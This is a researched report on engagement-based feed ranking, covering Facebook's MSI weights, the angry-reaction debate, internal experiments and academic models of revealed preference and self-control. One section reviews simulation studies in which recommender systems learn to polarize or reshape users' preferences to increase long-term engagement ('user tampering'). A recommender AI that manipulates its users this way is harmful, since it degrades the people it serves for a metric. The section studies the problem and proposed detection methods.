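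| Significant comment | 30 | 6 | 180 | 25 | 750 |
| Significant reshare | 30 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 120 |
| Total | | 146 | 400 | 109 | 1,150 |

The photograph gets more responses, but the article gets nearly three times as many points, mostly from comments. Facebook judged whether a comment was significant by its length, not its meaning. "You people are a disgrace" has five different words, so it earned as many points as a message of congratulation.

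The multiplier can reverse this result. Suppose interactions between friends count in full, and the photograph's responses all come from friends while the article's all come from strangers. The article's score falls to 345, below the photograph's 400. If the people arguing belong to the same group, the article keeps its 575 points and stays ahead. If someone reshares the article and their friends argue underneath, that argument could also earn full points because it is between people who know each other.

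### Setting the weights in little over a month

The News Feed team chose MSI as its goal in November 2017 and wanted the first version ready by the end of the year. In an internal note dated 21 December, staff recalled asking how they could use "rigorous research and science" to set the weights "in a little over one month". Metz described the methods they used.

In a set of surveys, more than 69,000 people in five of Facebook's largest countries reported which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and to receive. They cared more about who was interacting with them than about the type of interaction, and Facebook used this finding to adjust the multipliers. Many placed a low value on having their own posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as something between the sharer and the sharer's friends. Facebook still gave a reshare with a few added words 30 points, the same as a significant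 comment.

Staff also analysed experiments in which some posts received slightly more likes and others slightly more comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts people would write after each kind of feedback. This is a good way to find out what keeps people posting, which was the problem Facebook wanted to solve. But it doesn't reliably show what people find meaningful, because someone might return to answer an insult as readily as to thank a friend.

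A Facebook spokeswoman told Metz that a "significant amount of internal and external research" lay behind MSI. She said the company had tried various versions and run three tests, at different strengths, on a subset of users. She also denied that MSI was a "sea change", because the earlier ranking had already considered likes, comments and shares. Her account is consistent with the staff note. Facebook did a good deal of research, but quickly and to a deadline.

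Jenna Burrell, director of research at the nonprofit Data & Society, criticised the research described in the note, which mentioned no surveys about what people wrote in their posts and comments. She doubted that a metric could capture what Facebook was looking for. Ethan Zuckerman, a media scholar at the University of Massachusetts at Amherst, thought that a change of this size needed thousands of tests. He added that people in Myanmar used Facebook more as a news service than as a network of friends, so a ranking based on personal relationships did not suit them. Emoji could also mean different things in different places. In 2019 an employee pointed out that people in Myanmar took "haha" as an insult on a post that was not a joke.

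### What happened to use of the app

By Facebook's own measures, the change mostly worked. Hagey and Horwitz reported that tests in August 2018 showed it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. In a November 2019 research note that Metz saw, staff called MSI "beneficial for most metrics", including revenue, during 2018.

Hagey and Horwitz say that time spent on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, while Metz lists time spent looking at News Feed among the measures that rose. Both could be right if people spent less time elsewhere in the app, such as on video. A rise in News Feed time and revenue would make the change look less like the sacrifice Zuckerberg had described.

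Facebook also adjusted the policy in places where the policy reduced use. In April 2018 staff found that reliance on MSI was reducing the number of daily users of the Android app in India, and concluded that more recommended video could make up the loss. By the end of September Facebook had 11 countries on a "more balanced strategy" of MSI and video. In early 2019 the ranking team decided that MSI was no longer an effective way to increase sessions, the number of times people open the app, and that better ranking of public content would do more. Facebook had promised in its original announcement to show less video and public content.

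Users' opinions were mixed. According to one memo, posts from close connections were more trustworthy than posts from distant acquaintances, and people found them more meaningful. But Facebook repeatedly surveyed users in the summer of 2018 and found that many thought the quality of their feeds had declined.

### Complaints from publishers, parties and staff

In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to say that MSI ranking was not rewarding content that led to meaningful interactions. His example was a BuzzFeed list of 21 phrases that nearly every white person was supposedly guilty of using. It drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. BuzzFeed's posts about animals and self-care had trouble finding an audience. He said his staff felt pressure either to make bad content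 or to underperform.

Peretti had a commercial interest in the matter. BuzzFeed's traffic fell by 13% in the first half of 2018 compared with the previous six months, according to the analytics firm Comscore, and other publishers lost much more. But Facebook's staff found a similar pattern in their own data. In a November 2018 memo, one employee reported that posts linking to BuzzFeed received more clicks when they had more negative comments, and that the same was true of 13 other popular publishers and domains. The employee warned that some publishers would exploit this. The pattern alone doesn't prove that negative comments caused the clicks, because a provocative headline can attract both.

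In an internal report of April 2019, Facebook researchers wrote that several European political parties believed MSI had changed politics for the worse. A Polish party's social media team estimated that the ranking change had shifted its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement and that they felt trapped in negative campaigning. The researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India.

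These accounts matter because an ordinary A/B test misses most of the effect when people change what they post. But they are the parties' explanations of their own conduct, and a party that campaigns harshly has reason to blame the platform. Independent figures from Spain do not settle the question. Constella Intelligence, a digital risk firm, found that insults and threats on public Facebook pages about social and political debate rose by 43% over 15 months. That period began after the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, and those clashes could have produced much of the rise.

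Brad Parscale, digital strategist for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, saw a different bias. He told Hagey and Horwitz that Facebook used the word "healthy" as cover for reducing the spread of conservative videos. He had noticed political videos doing worse as early as mid-2017, before Facebook adopted MSI.

Haugen described the incentive in stronger terms than most of the staff memos did. "Anger and hate is the easiest way to grow on Facebook," she told the British Parliament in October 2021. The memos on publishers and parties support the claim that anger could bring a post more attention, but they don't show that it was the easiest way to grow, because they don't compare it with every other way of gaining an audience.

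### The angry reaction

Facebook added five emoji reactions to the like button in 2016: love, haha, wow, sad and angry. From 2017 its ranking counted each as five likes. The Washington Post article *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) traced this weight using the leaked documents. Facebook reasoned that choosing an emoji took an extra step and so showed a stronger response. In public it said only that reactions counted "a little more than likes".

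One employee asked whether the new weight would fill the feed with more controversial posts than agreeable ones, and a colleague said it was possible. Zuckerberg once suggested in a public reply that users could press the angry face to show they disliked something, but Facebook would have shown anyone who did so more posts of the same kind.

Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* complained that the Post's headline led some readers to think Facebook had singled out anger. All five emoji had the same weight, and the Cato Institute pointed out that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry". In a 2020 document, Facebook counted 11 billion love reactions a week and 429 million angry ones. At five points each, love would contribute 55 billion points a week and anger about 2 billion.

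That answers the claim that Facebook's formula favoured anger over affection in general, but it does not address the posts where angry reactions were concentrated. In 2019 the company's data scientists found that angry reactions were "much more frequent" on political misinformation, toxic political posts, low-quality news and false health claims. Equal weights could therefore have little effect on the average feed and still boost the worst political posts considerably.

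The documents contain more evidence about the effects of some reductions than others. In 2018 Facebook cut the weight of every reaction to four likes, and Merrill and Oremus report no measured effect. In April 2019 it added a mechanism to demote posts with a disproportionate share of angry reactions, but the documents do not make clear how Facebook used the mechanism or whether it helped. Later that year staff proposed giving the emoji different weights, with some worth no more than a like or nothing at all. At the last minute, Facebook dropped the plan to make the change worldwide. A staff member later wrote that "the voice of caution won out" when Facebook did not distinguish between emotions.

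Employees made a reasonable argument for caution, noting that anger was a "core human emotion" and that posts that make people angry might be essential to protests against corrupt governments. Reason magazine made a similar argument, citing videos of police abusing innocent people. With a weight of zero, an angry reaction does nothing to help a post spread, even when the anger is justified. The earlier weight of five points was also a judgement about anger, although Facebook had made it without distinguishing between emotions.

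Further research found that people consistently disliked receiving angry reactions on their own posts, even from friends. In 2020 Facebook cut the value of all the reactions to one and a half likes each, then in September set the angry reaction to zero and raised "love" to two. Public relations played a part in the final choice. In a July proposal, staff wrote that they had asked the communications department whether 0 or 0.5 would be more "externally defendable".

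After the angry weight went to zero, company data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, less disturbing content and less graphic violence, while their activity on Facebook did not change. Merrill and Oremus concluded that there had been no trade-off after all. But Facebook had adjusted other signals at about the same time. For instance, it had stopped counting single-character comments, which had been worth 15 likes. Unless its data scientists tested the angry weight separately, some of the improvement may have come from those adjustments.

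The change also left the larger weights in place. If all 40 reactions to the invented article are angry, the zero weight lowers its score by 200 points. The article still has 950 points, far more than the puppy post, because most of its score comes from comments.

### Proposed fixes and Zuckerberg's condition

Data scientists on Facebook's integrity team, which worked on the quality and trustworthiness of content, focused on reshares. In April 2019 one of them proposed reducing the spread of "deep reshares", posts that reach someone who is neither a friend nor a follower of the original author. Others later examined a part of the ranking called downstream MSI, which raised a post in a user's feed if the software calculated that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. The ranking also counted the user's own predicted response.

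The internal Facebook post *Big Levers Ranking Experiment* sets out a month-long test of three remedies in countries that the company considered at risk of violence. The United States was not included. One remedy slowed posts moving quickly along a reshare chain, another demoted posts two or more reshares from the original, and the third removed the prediction of downstream shares for all content. In most of these countries, the test covered 4% of users, with 3% divided among the three remedies and 1% left as a control group. None of the remedies required anyone to judge individual posts, so they could work in languages where Facebook had few fact-checkers and its automatic classifiers were weak. The staff planned to look at inflammatory content, misinformation and "core growth metrics like MSI and Sessions".

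In spring 2020 Facebook reduced the effect of downstream MSI on political and health posts, after early tests showed that this limited the spread of false content. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then asked Zuckerberg to extend the change to other subjects. She told colleagues afterwards that he was open to testing it but didn't think they could "go broad". She added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

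The proposal was meant to reduce the spread of posts that people were likely to comment on and reshare. MSI counted comments and reshares, so some loss of MSI would have been a sign that the proposal was working. Zuckerberg's condition allowed small losses, and Facebook had already accepted the change for politics and health. But the condition still made approval depend on MSI, a metric that staff held partly responsible for the problem.

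Facebook's existing demotions did not work on posts with extremely high scores. The company could halve the score of a post it thought was bad, which was enough for most posts because the average score was a few hundred. But in 2019 a data scientist found that scores had no upper limit and that a few reached a billion. Halving a billion leaves 500 million, so the post stays at the top. Very large weights could help posts spread in this way. To encourage live video, Facebook had let its weight go as high as 600, and according to one document this helped several low-quality videos spread extremely fast. The company capped the weight at 60 after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021.

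In another experiment, which did not depend on the type of interaction, the team trained a model to predict which posts users would consider "bad for the world" and demoted those posts. The New York Times' *Roiled by Election, Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* reported in November 2020 that the demotion reduced the visibility of objectionable content in early tests, but people opened Facebook less often. An internal summary called the results good except for the decrease in sessions, "which motivated us to try a different approach". According to Gizmodo, Facebook ran a second experiment and released a less aggressive version that had a smaller effect on sessions and time spent.

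This experiment is some of the clearest evidence of how Facebook treated engagement when it conflicted with another aim. The company had a version that reduced objectionable content more, but it chose a weaker one because the stronger version reduced use. The weaker version still gave users some of the benefit. One possible explanation for the fall in sessions is that some people missed posts they enjoyed, even though they or others thought those posts were bad for the world.

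### Facebook's defence and the question of causes

Facebook rejected the idea that it rewarded anger for profit. Nick Clegg, then its head of global affairs, gave the company's fullest reply in *You and the Algorithm* (Clegg, 2021), published in March 2021, months before the Haugen disclosures. He wrote that critics treated people as powerless victims of machines, when users' own choices helped to decide what they saw. He compared ranking to a dinner for which one partner buys the ingredients and the other cooks. He also argued that pushing users towards ever more extreme content would be against Facebook's financial interest and would damage its reputation.

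The Independent quoted his statement that Facebook's systems "are not designed to reward provocative content" and that the company reduces the distribution of sensational and misleading posts. The newspaper noted that Zuckerberg himself had said the company's research found that users were more likely to share sensational content, no matter where Facebook drew the line on what it allowed.

Users do shape their feeds by what they do, as Clegg said, but they did not choose how many points each action was worth. Someone who wrote an angry comment to condemn a post could not know that the comment might earn the post 30 points. Clegg accepted that people needed to see more of how ranking worked and to have more control over it. The day he published the essay, Facebook let users switch to a chronological feed, according to City A.M.'s *Nick Clegg defends Facebook algorithms as platform revamps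 news feed*.

His argument about Facebook's interests is plausible over several years, since unhappy users may leave and advertisers may object. It explains particular decisions less well, because the company often judged them by sessions and MSI over much shorter periods. In written answers to senators, Facebook (2021) said that it evaluated staff on many goals, including safety and the prevalence of objectionable content, and not on any single metric. That is compatible with Stepanov's memo, because a team can have many goals and still be unable to launch a change that lowers one of them.

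When the Wall Street Journal published its findings, Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. The documents cannot refute this, and few of the staff memos claimed otherwise. They are strong evidence of what Facebook's employees measured, proposed and feared, and of the reasons they gave one another. Where staff compared randomly chosen groups, the documents are also good evidence of cause and effect, but these tests cover limited periods and mostly measure what people saw and did in the app. Later randomised experiments during the 2020 US election changed what people saw without substantially changing how polarized they were, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook’s Role in Driving Polarization*.

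The record is also incomplete, because it contains only what Haugen disclosed, after redaction. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin published 37 of the files in *Here’s What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, but held back two parts of a series on the MSI metric because they contained sensitive information. In one of the published files, a presentation from May 2018, an employee asked whether ranking is good at all. The employee answered "Probably", citing the immediate fall in use wherever Facebook turned ranking off, but argued that ranking also let people collect friends they did not care about and discouraged personal posts. Colleagues disagreed in the comments, as employees did on other posts, so a single memo is evidence of what its author thought, and not necessarily of what the company had concluded.

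In August 2021 Facebook said it was gradually expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political content. Lars Backstrom, the vice president of engineering in charge of News Feed ranking, said the company felt that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the disadvantages of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits. Stepanov had taken a similar proposal to Zuckerberg almost a year and a half earlier.

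## Why behaviour can misreport what people want

Goodrow said that viewers were happier watching more, and Clegg said that users' own choices shape their feeds. Both relied on the inference that, because people choose what is good for them, those who use a service more must be getting more out of it. If so, a platform that maximizes engagement also serves its users. But better predictions and larger A/B tests can't correct a systematic error in this inference, because they only make the platform better at supplying what people use, whether or not they value it.

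### The case for trusting behaviour

Behaviour can misreport what people want, even though it takes time and is therefore harder to fake than a survey answer. In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024) recall that one of them joined Netflix when it still posted DVDs, ordered the nearly four-hour *Lawrence of Arabia* first, and returned it unwatched four months later. A system that treated the order as evidence of preference would have recommended more epics. They also cite a study by Milkman and colleagues of the DVD service Quickflix, which found a similar gap between the films customers queued to rent and the order in which they watched them.

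Surveys also produce few answers and noisy ones, so they can miss small changes that would show up in behavioural data.

There is also a moral argument against platforms overriding people's choices. Someone has to decide which choices don't count, and people who want trivial content demoted are usually thinking of other people's tastes. A company has no obvious authority to tell an adult that a documentary would be a better use of the evening than boxing.

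Personalisation also has measurable benefits. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) studied 35 days of viewing in early 2025 by about two million US Netflix users. It modelled each day as a choice between roughly 7,000 titles and watching nothing. In the model, a title's appeal depended on the viewer's tastes, inferred from past viewing, plus a bonus if Netflix had recommended it.

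Netflix recommends titles to people who are already likely to watch them, which makes it hard to separate the effect of a recommendation from the user's existing interest. To do so, the researchers used the variation in recommendations that remained after accounting for what the system knew about each user, which they attribute to the system's random exploration. They then checked the model against an experiment in which Netflix showed certain categories of title more often, with about a million users in each group. The model's predictions of how viewing would move between titles had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual changes.

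Finally, the researchers replaced Netflix's recommendations in the model with simpler ones. Engagement, here the chance that someone watches anything on a given day, fell by 16% with random recommendations, by 12% with a list of the most popular titles, and by 4% with matrix factorization, the type of method Netflix had used ten years earlier. Viewing was also much less varied with the popular list and the older method. These are sizeable effects for a business, but in the model 84% of engagement would remain even with random recommendations, partly because people can search for titles and the simulation left the "continue watching" row unchanged.

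Zielnicki and colleagues declined to make precise claims about what the recommendations are worth to users. They expect greater retention to reflect some benefit to customers, but their model treats a recommendation only as an increase in a title's appeal, which could have several causes with different implications for welfare. The recommendation might tell someone about a film they will love, for example, or show them a thumbnail that is hard to ignore. Five of the six researchers worked for Netflix and held a financial stake in it, and the other had been a paid contractor, so they had little reason to understate the benefits.

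*Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) cites a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues at Wayfair, an online furniture shop, in which personalised rankings produced substantial gains for consumers compared with a bestseller list, though some gained much more than others. Someone buying a sofa has a reason to think first because they have to pay for it and live with it, whereas the next video on a free feed starts within seconds.

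### An impulsive self and a reflective self

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows how a platform can misjudge what users value from what they use, even if its only aim is to make them happy. The paper compares the platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing that a guest has emptied it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping that someone would move the bowl.

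In their model, each user has an impulsive self, which reacts to the item on the screen, and a reflective self, which looks ahead. The user sees one item after another, and four quantities determine what happens:

- v̄ is the average benefit of an item to the reflective self, while it is still interested.
- W is the benefit the user would get by spending the same time elsewhere.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
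- p is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self, in which case the user goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and his co-authors call this "moreishness".

A session has two phases. In the first, the reflective self is still interested. It always gets one item and goes on with probability q each time, so this phase lasts 1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1 − q) items on average. Each gives a net benefit of v̄ − W. In the second phase, the reflective self has had enough, but the user stays for as long as items keep appealing to the impulsive self. That adds p + p² + … = p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs W because the user gains nothing from it and could have been elsewhere. Therefore:

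expected items per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net benefit = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app. If the expected net benefit is negative, the user stays away and both quantities are zero.

The table uses invented values, with v̄ = 1.5 and W = 1 throughout.

| Feed | p | q | Items per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.900 | 11 | 4 |
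| More tempting | 0.80 | 0.900 | 14 | 1 |
| More interesting | 0.50 | 0.923 | 14 | 5.5 |
| Far more tempting | 0.90 | 0.900 | 0 | 0 |

In the original feed, the user sees ten items they want, each with a net benefit of 0.5, and one they don't want, with a net benefit of −1. The more tempting feed adds three more unwanted items, which lowers the total net benefit from 4 to 1. The more interesting feed adds three wanted items instead, which raises the total from 4 to 5.5. Both changes lengthen the session by 27%, so an A/B test that measured only session length would show the same result for both.

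With the far more tempting feed, a session would last 19 items and leave the user 4 units worse off, so the user never opens the app. As p rises from 0.5, sessions would lengthen steadily to 15 items, and then the user would suddenly stop opening the app. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to people who use a service heavily and then delete their accounts. They also prove that when temptation is the only thing a platform can vary, the feed with the longest sessions gives the user zero net benefit.

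### When engagement and benefit rise together

If p is zero, the user stops as soon as the reflective self has had enough. Making the platform's items better and more interesting will then lead to both longer sessions and happier users. The revealed-preference argument assumes this situation.

Tempting items can also be better. Suppose each item's average benefit is 1.5 + p, with q and W still 0.9 and 1. As p rises from zero to about 0.68, sessions lengthen from 10 items to 12, and the net benefit rises from 5 to 9.7. Past that point, sessions keep getting longer but the net benefit falls, reaching zero at about 24 items. A company could therefore have good evidence that engagement and satisfaction rise together in its product and still harm its users by pushing engagement further.

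Kleinberg and colleagues prove, more generally, that maximizing engagement gives users nearly the greatest benefit available when no content on a platform is very tempting and all of it is about equally valuable. Suppose that p never exceeds 0.05, v̄ always lies within 0.05 of 1.5, and the best feed for users has ten-item sessions. By their formula, users lose at most about 1.1 units by getting the most engaging feed instead. Nearly all of that potential loss comes from the small differences in value, which add up over every item in a session.

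The two measures can also diverge without temptation. Suppose p is zero and W is 1, and someone wants to learn a practical skill. One set of two videos teaches it, with each video worth 4, for a net benefit of 6. Another set takes ten videos worth 1.5 each, for a net benefit of 5. The second set gets more engagement because it takes longer to teach the skill. The search engineers made the same objection to Goodrow's ten-minute bow-tie video. Goodrow gave feedback on the paper, according to its acknowledgements.

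The number of people who come back is better evidence of what people want than the length of their visits, because in the model the reflective self decides whether to open the app. If sessions get longer while fewer people visit, temptation is a likely cause. The model therefore gives some support to Facebook's use of sessions to test ranking changes. But people also open apps out of habit. In the phone experiment described below, over 70% of participants said they often or always checked their phones immediately after waking, so a rise in visits may also come from impulse.

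Changes to the interface can also help show whether people want what they watch. If autoplay increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish. If many people leave as soon as the app suggests a break, they probably already wanted to stop.

The number of choices also matters. If each thumbnail has a 20% chance of tempting the user, a row of five has a 67% chance that at least one will. But a longer row also gives the reflective self better options, so adding choices could help or harm the user. In the examples that Kleinberg and colleagues computed, maximizing engagement tended to require more choices than were best for the user, but they also constructed a case where it required fewer.

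The model uses no platform data, so it shows what could happen, not how often it does. It also assumes that users' real preferences are the ones they hold on reflection. A defender of revealed preference can reasonably ask why these should always override what users enjoy in the moment.

### Temptation and the alternatives

Anwar and colleagues look at which item a person picks instead of how long they stay. They give each item two values for each user: enrichment, meaning the benefit of consuming it, and temptation, meaning its immediate appeal. The user picks the option with the highest choice score:

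choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

Here λ is the weight, between 0 and 1, that enrichment gets at the moment of choosing. The options always include something outside the platform. The table uses invented values and λ = 0.4.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 9 | 1 | 4.2 |
| Good thriller | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Compilation of pranks | 1 | 10 | 6.4 |
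| Outside option: scrolling another app | 1 | 7 | 4.6 |
| Outside option: studying for an exam | 10 | 1 | 4.6 |

Suppose the user can leave to scroll another app. If the platform recommends only the documentary, the user leaves to scroll and gets 1 unit of enrichment. If it recommends only the thriller, the user watches it and gets 6. If it offers the thriller and the pranks together, the user picks the pranks and gets 1. Recommending the most worthwhile option can therefore fail as badly as recommending the most tempting one. Luis von Ahn, who created the language app Duolingo, has described a similar trade-off between teaching users more and keeping them.

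If the alternative is studying, the thriller draws the student away from something worth 10 to something worth 6, and it would be best to recommend nothing. But both alternatives have the same choice score, 4.6, so the student's clicks on the platform would be identical in the two cases. The platform could not tell from any amount of click data whether the thriller had replaced time on a worse app or interrupted studying.

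Anwar and colleagues propose ranking items by how much enrichment the user can be expected to get, given what they will choose. They prove that choosing the best recommendations one round at a time is optimal if the platform knows every value in the table and how likely each alternative is. Real platforms don't know these things, so the researchers estimate them from choices and ratings, assuming that people give more weight to enrichment when they rate something than when they pick it. Their method did better than ranking by engagement or by enrichment alone, in simulations and on MovieLens, a public set of film ratings. They think it suits YouTube and Netflix better than X or Instagram, where seeing a post and consuming it are almost the same thing.

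### Steering a feed by refusing

Users might be able to correct the feed themselves by ignoring what they don't want to see again. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models what this would require of them. A user's reflective self decides whether to start an item, and their impulsive self determines how long they stay with it. The algorithm learns from both and shows whatever it predicts will hold the user longest.

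Suppose someone wants calm music while working but also loves a singer whose songs are distracting. The singer's songs keep them listening for 20 minutes on average, and calm music for 5. If they accept both whenever offered, the algorithm will keep playing the singer. To make calm music the better choice for the algorithm, they have to accept the singer less than a quarter (5/20) of the time. Each time they refuse, they give up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later. It is also harder to show that their preferences differ if many other listeners really do want the singer, because the algorithm starts from what is typical.

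Shirali proves that there is a critical horizon, the minimum distance ahead that users must plan for refusing to be worthwhile. Users who plan less far ahead end up serving the algorithm's objective. A small, deliberate signal such as an extra click can shorten the horizon considerably, because it lets users show disinterest without turning down so much. X's "not interested" button works in roughly this way. The model assumes that the algorithm can work out users' strategies correctly, which favours users.

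Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that fast, emotional reactions are more frequent than considered judgements and more alike from person to person, so a model trained to predict behaviour will learn them best. She does not measure this, but the argument fits how platforms collect data. A platform may record hundreds of a user's quick reactions in an evening, but nothing about what the user thought of that evening the next day.

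### What people do when they can set limits

The best field evidence on self-control comes from *Digital Addiction* by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), who recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Participants installed an Android app that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers randomly assigned two treatments, independently of each other.

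In one experiment, some participants were offered $2.50 for each hour by which they cut their use of six apps over three weeks. They used the apps for 56 minutes a day less than the control group, a reduction of 39%. The difference was still 19 minutes a day in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes a day in the three weeks after that. This lasting effect is evidence of habit formation, meaning that using an app today increases the desire to use it later.

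The other treatment let people set a daily limit for each app, starting the next day. In most cases they could not immediately override it. Nobody paid them to set limits, but 78% set ones that constrained their use and kept them through the final weeks. Average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Participants were willing to give up $4.20 on average to keep the feature for three weeks. They would have had no reason to pay for limits if they always did what they thought best.

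The limits also counter the charge of paternalism, because people decided for themselves how much use was too much. Setting a limit is behaviour too, and people who set one give up something they will want later. The experiment therefore reveals two conflicting preferences in the same person. A feed trained on clicks and minutes learns only from the choices people make inside the app.

Allcott and colleagues combined the two results in an economic model and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. This is more than double the 22 minutes that the limits removed, because the model also counts the habits that overuse builds. The estimate depends on assumptions about how demand responds to price and how quickly habits fade. The experiment took place early in the coronavirus pandemic, the participants had volunteered, and the surveys walked them through setting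 limits, which probably increased the effect. Gentzkow disclosed that he had done litigation consulting for clients including Facebook.

Participants also varied widely around the average. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report in *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on the same experiment, that self-control problems accounted for less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% did not want to change their phone time, and most thought their phones made their lives better.

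People can therefore overuse social media and still gain a large overall benefit from it. The brief estimates that self-control problems cost American users about $20 billion a year, while other estimates of what a single platform is worth to its American users range from $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year. The bonus for cutting back raised a general index of wellbeing by a modest 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because people could concentrate better, and had no significant effect on happiness, anxiety or depression. All the participants were adults, so the results may not hold for teenagers.

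These findings support a moderate version of the revealed-preference argument. If the estimate is right, people would have chosen in advance to spend more than two-thirds of the time they spent on these apps. But a platform that runs A/B tests is looking for extra minutes, and overuse may account for a larger share of those than of total time. The experiment cannot show whether it does, or how much overuse the ranking causes, because the researchers changed people's limits and incentives but not the ranking. Allcott and colleagues suggest that researchers should distinguish features that make people want to use an app more in future from features that make them want to restrict their use, since both increase time spent.

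Use can overstate value even when people have perfect self-control. The brief cites research by Bursztyn and colleagues, who found that users placed a positive value on social media when asked about it in isolation, but that this value became negative once it included the harm to non-users. Someone may stay on an app mainly because all their friends are there and they would miss out by leaving, while wishing that nobody used it. Their minutes look the same in the data as those of someone who loves the app.

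### Serving preferences or changing them

All of these models take people's preferences as given, even when those preferences conflict. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a recommender system could also increase engagement by changing what people want. He argued that an algorithm that maximizes clicks does best by making its users more predictable, because it can then reliably show them things they will click on. He added that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable. The algorithm could change users' views in this way without any understanding of politics, using only feedback on which sequences of posts led to more clicks.

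Whether a system has this incentive depends on how its builders train it. The ranking models described at the start of this report predict the response to one post at a time, and their training gives them no credit if that post makes the user easier to please next month. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, trains a system to choose actions that bring the most total reward over time. If showing someone angry posts this week leads to more clicks later, the training can reward the system for showing them.

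Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), asked whether a system trained only for immediate accuracy could still change its users. They built a simple simulation of content recommendation and added an outer loop that repeatedly replaced the worst-performing learners with copies of the best. With that loop in place, the simulated users' interests drifted further. They proposed rotating the learners between groups of users, so that no learner would benefit from changes it had caused. A platform's launch rule resembles the outer loop because it keeps whichever version scores better after several weeks, but the researchers did not test a real launch process.

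Evans and Kasirzadeh call it "user tampering" when a system manipulates people's opinions to increase long-term engagement. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), they simulated a recommender of political content that used a standard form of reinforcement learning. It consistently learned to polarize the simulated users with its early recommendations and then serve them content that matched their new views.

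Carroll and colleagues, including Russell, looked for a way to detect such shifts before a system goes live. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), they trained a model on past interactions to predict how a new recommender would change users' preferences. They then penalized recommenders that moved preferences too far from a "safe" path, such as the one those preferences might have followed without the system's interference. In simulation, this avoided manipulative behaviour while still producing engagement. Choosing the safe path is a moral judgement, because people's tastes always change and some changes are welcome. For example, a person may be glad to have discovered opera through recommendations, even though the new taste also makes them easier to recommend things to.

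In all three studies, the researchers wrote the rules for how simulated users changed their minds. The results show that an algorithm can find and exploit such rules when they exist, but not that real people follow them or that any deployed system has learned to exploit them.

Researchers have observed some parts of the process in real people. In the bonus experiment, using an app affected how much people wanted to use it weeks later, although this result is about app use, not beliefs. Lerman describes MusicLab, an experiment in which people chose from a list of songs by unknown artists, ranked by earlier downloads. Early popularity led to more downloads, and the same songs did very differently in identical settings. The ranking clearly changed what people chose, but it may not have changed their taste in music.

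The evidence on political views is weaker still. Liu and colleagues found little effect in experiments on a YouTube-like site, but the experiments were too short to rule out change over years. To test Russell's claim on a real platform, researchers would have to randomly assign people to different objectives for many months, measure their preferences separately from their clicks, and check whether people whose preferences shifted had also become easier to predict.

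## What engagement ranking changes in the feed and in its readers

Several research teams have turned off engagement ranking for some of a platform's users, or turned it on for users who didn't have it, and measured the difference. None of these experiments lasted long enough to test Russell's claim, but they show how ranking changes what people see on real platforms and whether a few weeks or months of it changes what they think.

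### Amplified compared with what?

A claim that ranking amplifies angry posts means that people see more of them than they would in some other feed, so it has no definite meaning until someone specifies that feed. Researchers usually choose a chronological feed, because many users could switch to one and it holds constant whom they follow. Earlier studies had found that emotional posts get more engagement, but Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) point out in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that ranking may not be the reason. People may have chosen to follow accounts that post such things.

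A chronological feed is also biased, towards accounts that post often. Suppose someone follows a newspaper that posts 41 times a day and nine friends who each post once a day. The newspaper supplies 82% of the chronological feed. A ranked feed that gives it half the places demotes it compared with the chronological feed, but amplifies it compared with a feed that gives all ten accounts equal space.

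The usual feed differs from a chronological one in its candidates, filters and demotions as well as its objective. Experiments that swap one feed for the other test all these differences at once, so their results can't be attributed to the engagement weights alone.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

The largest test was a collaboration between academics and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues gave some users a chronological feed and left others with the usual ranking. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users agreed to take part, according to Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (2023). The study ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, Courthouse News reported.

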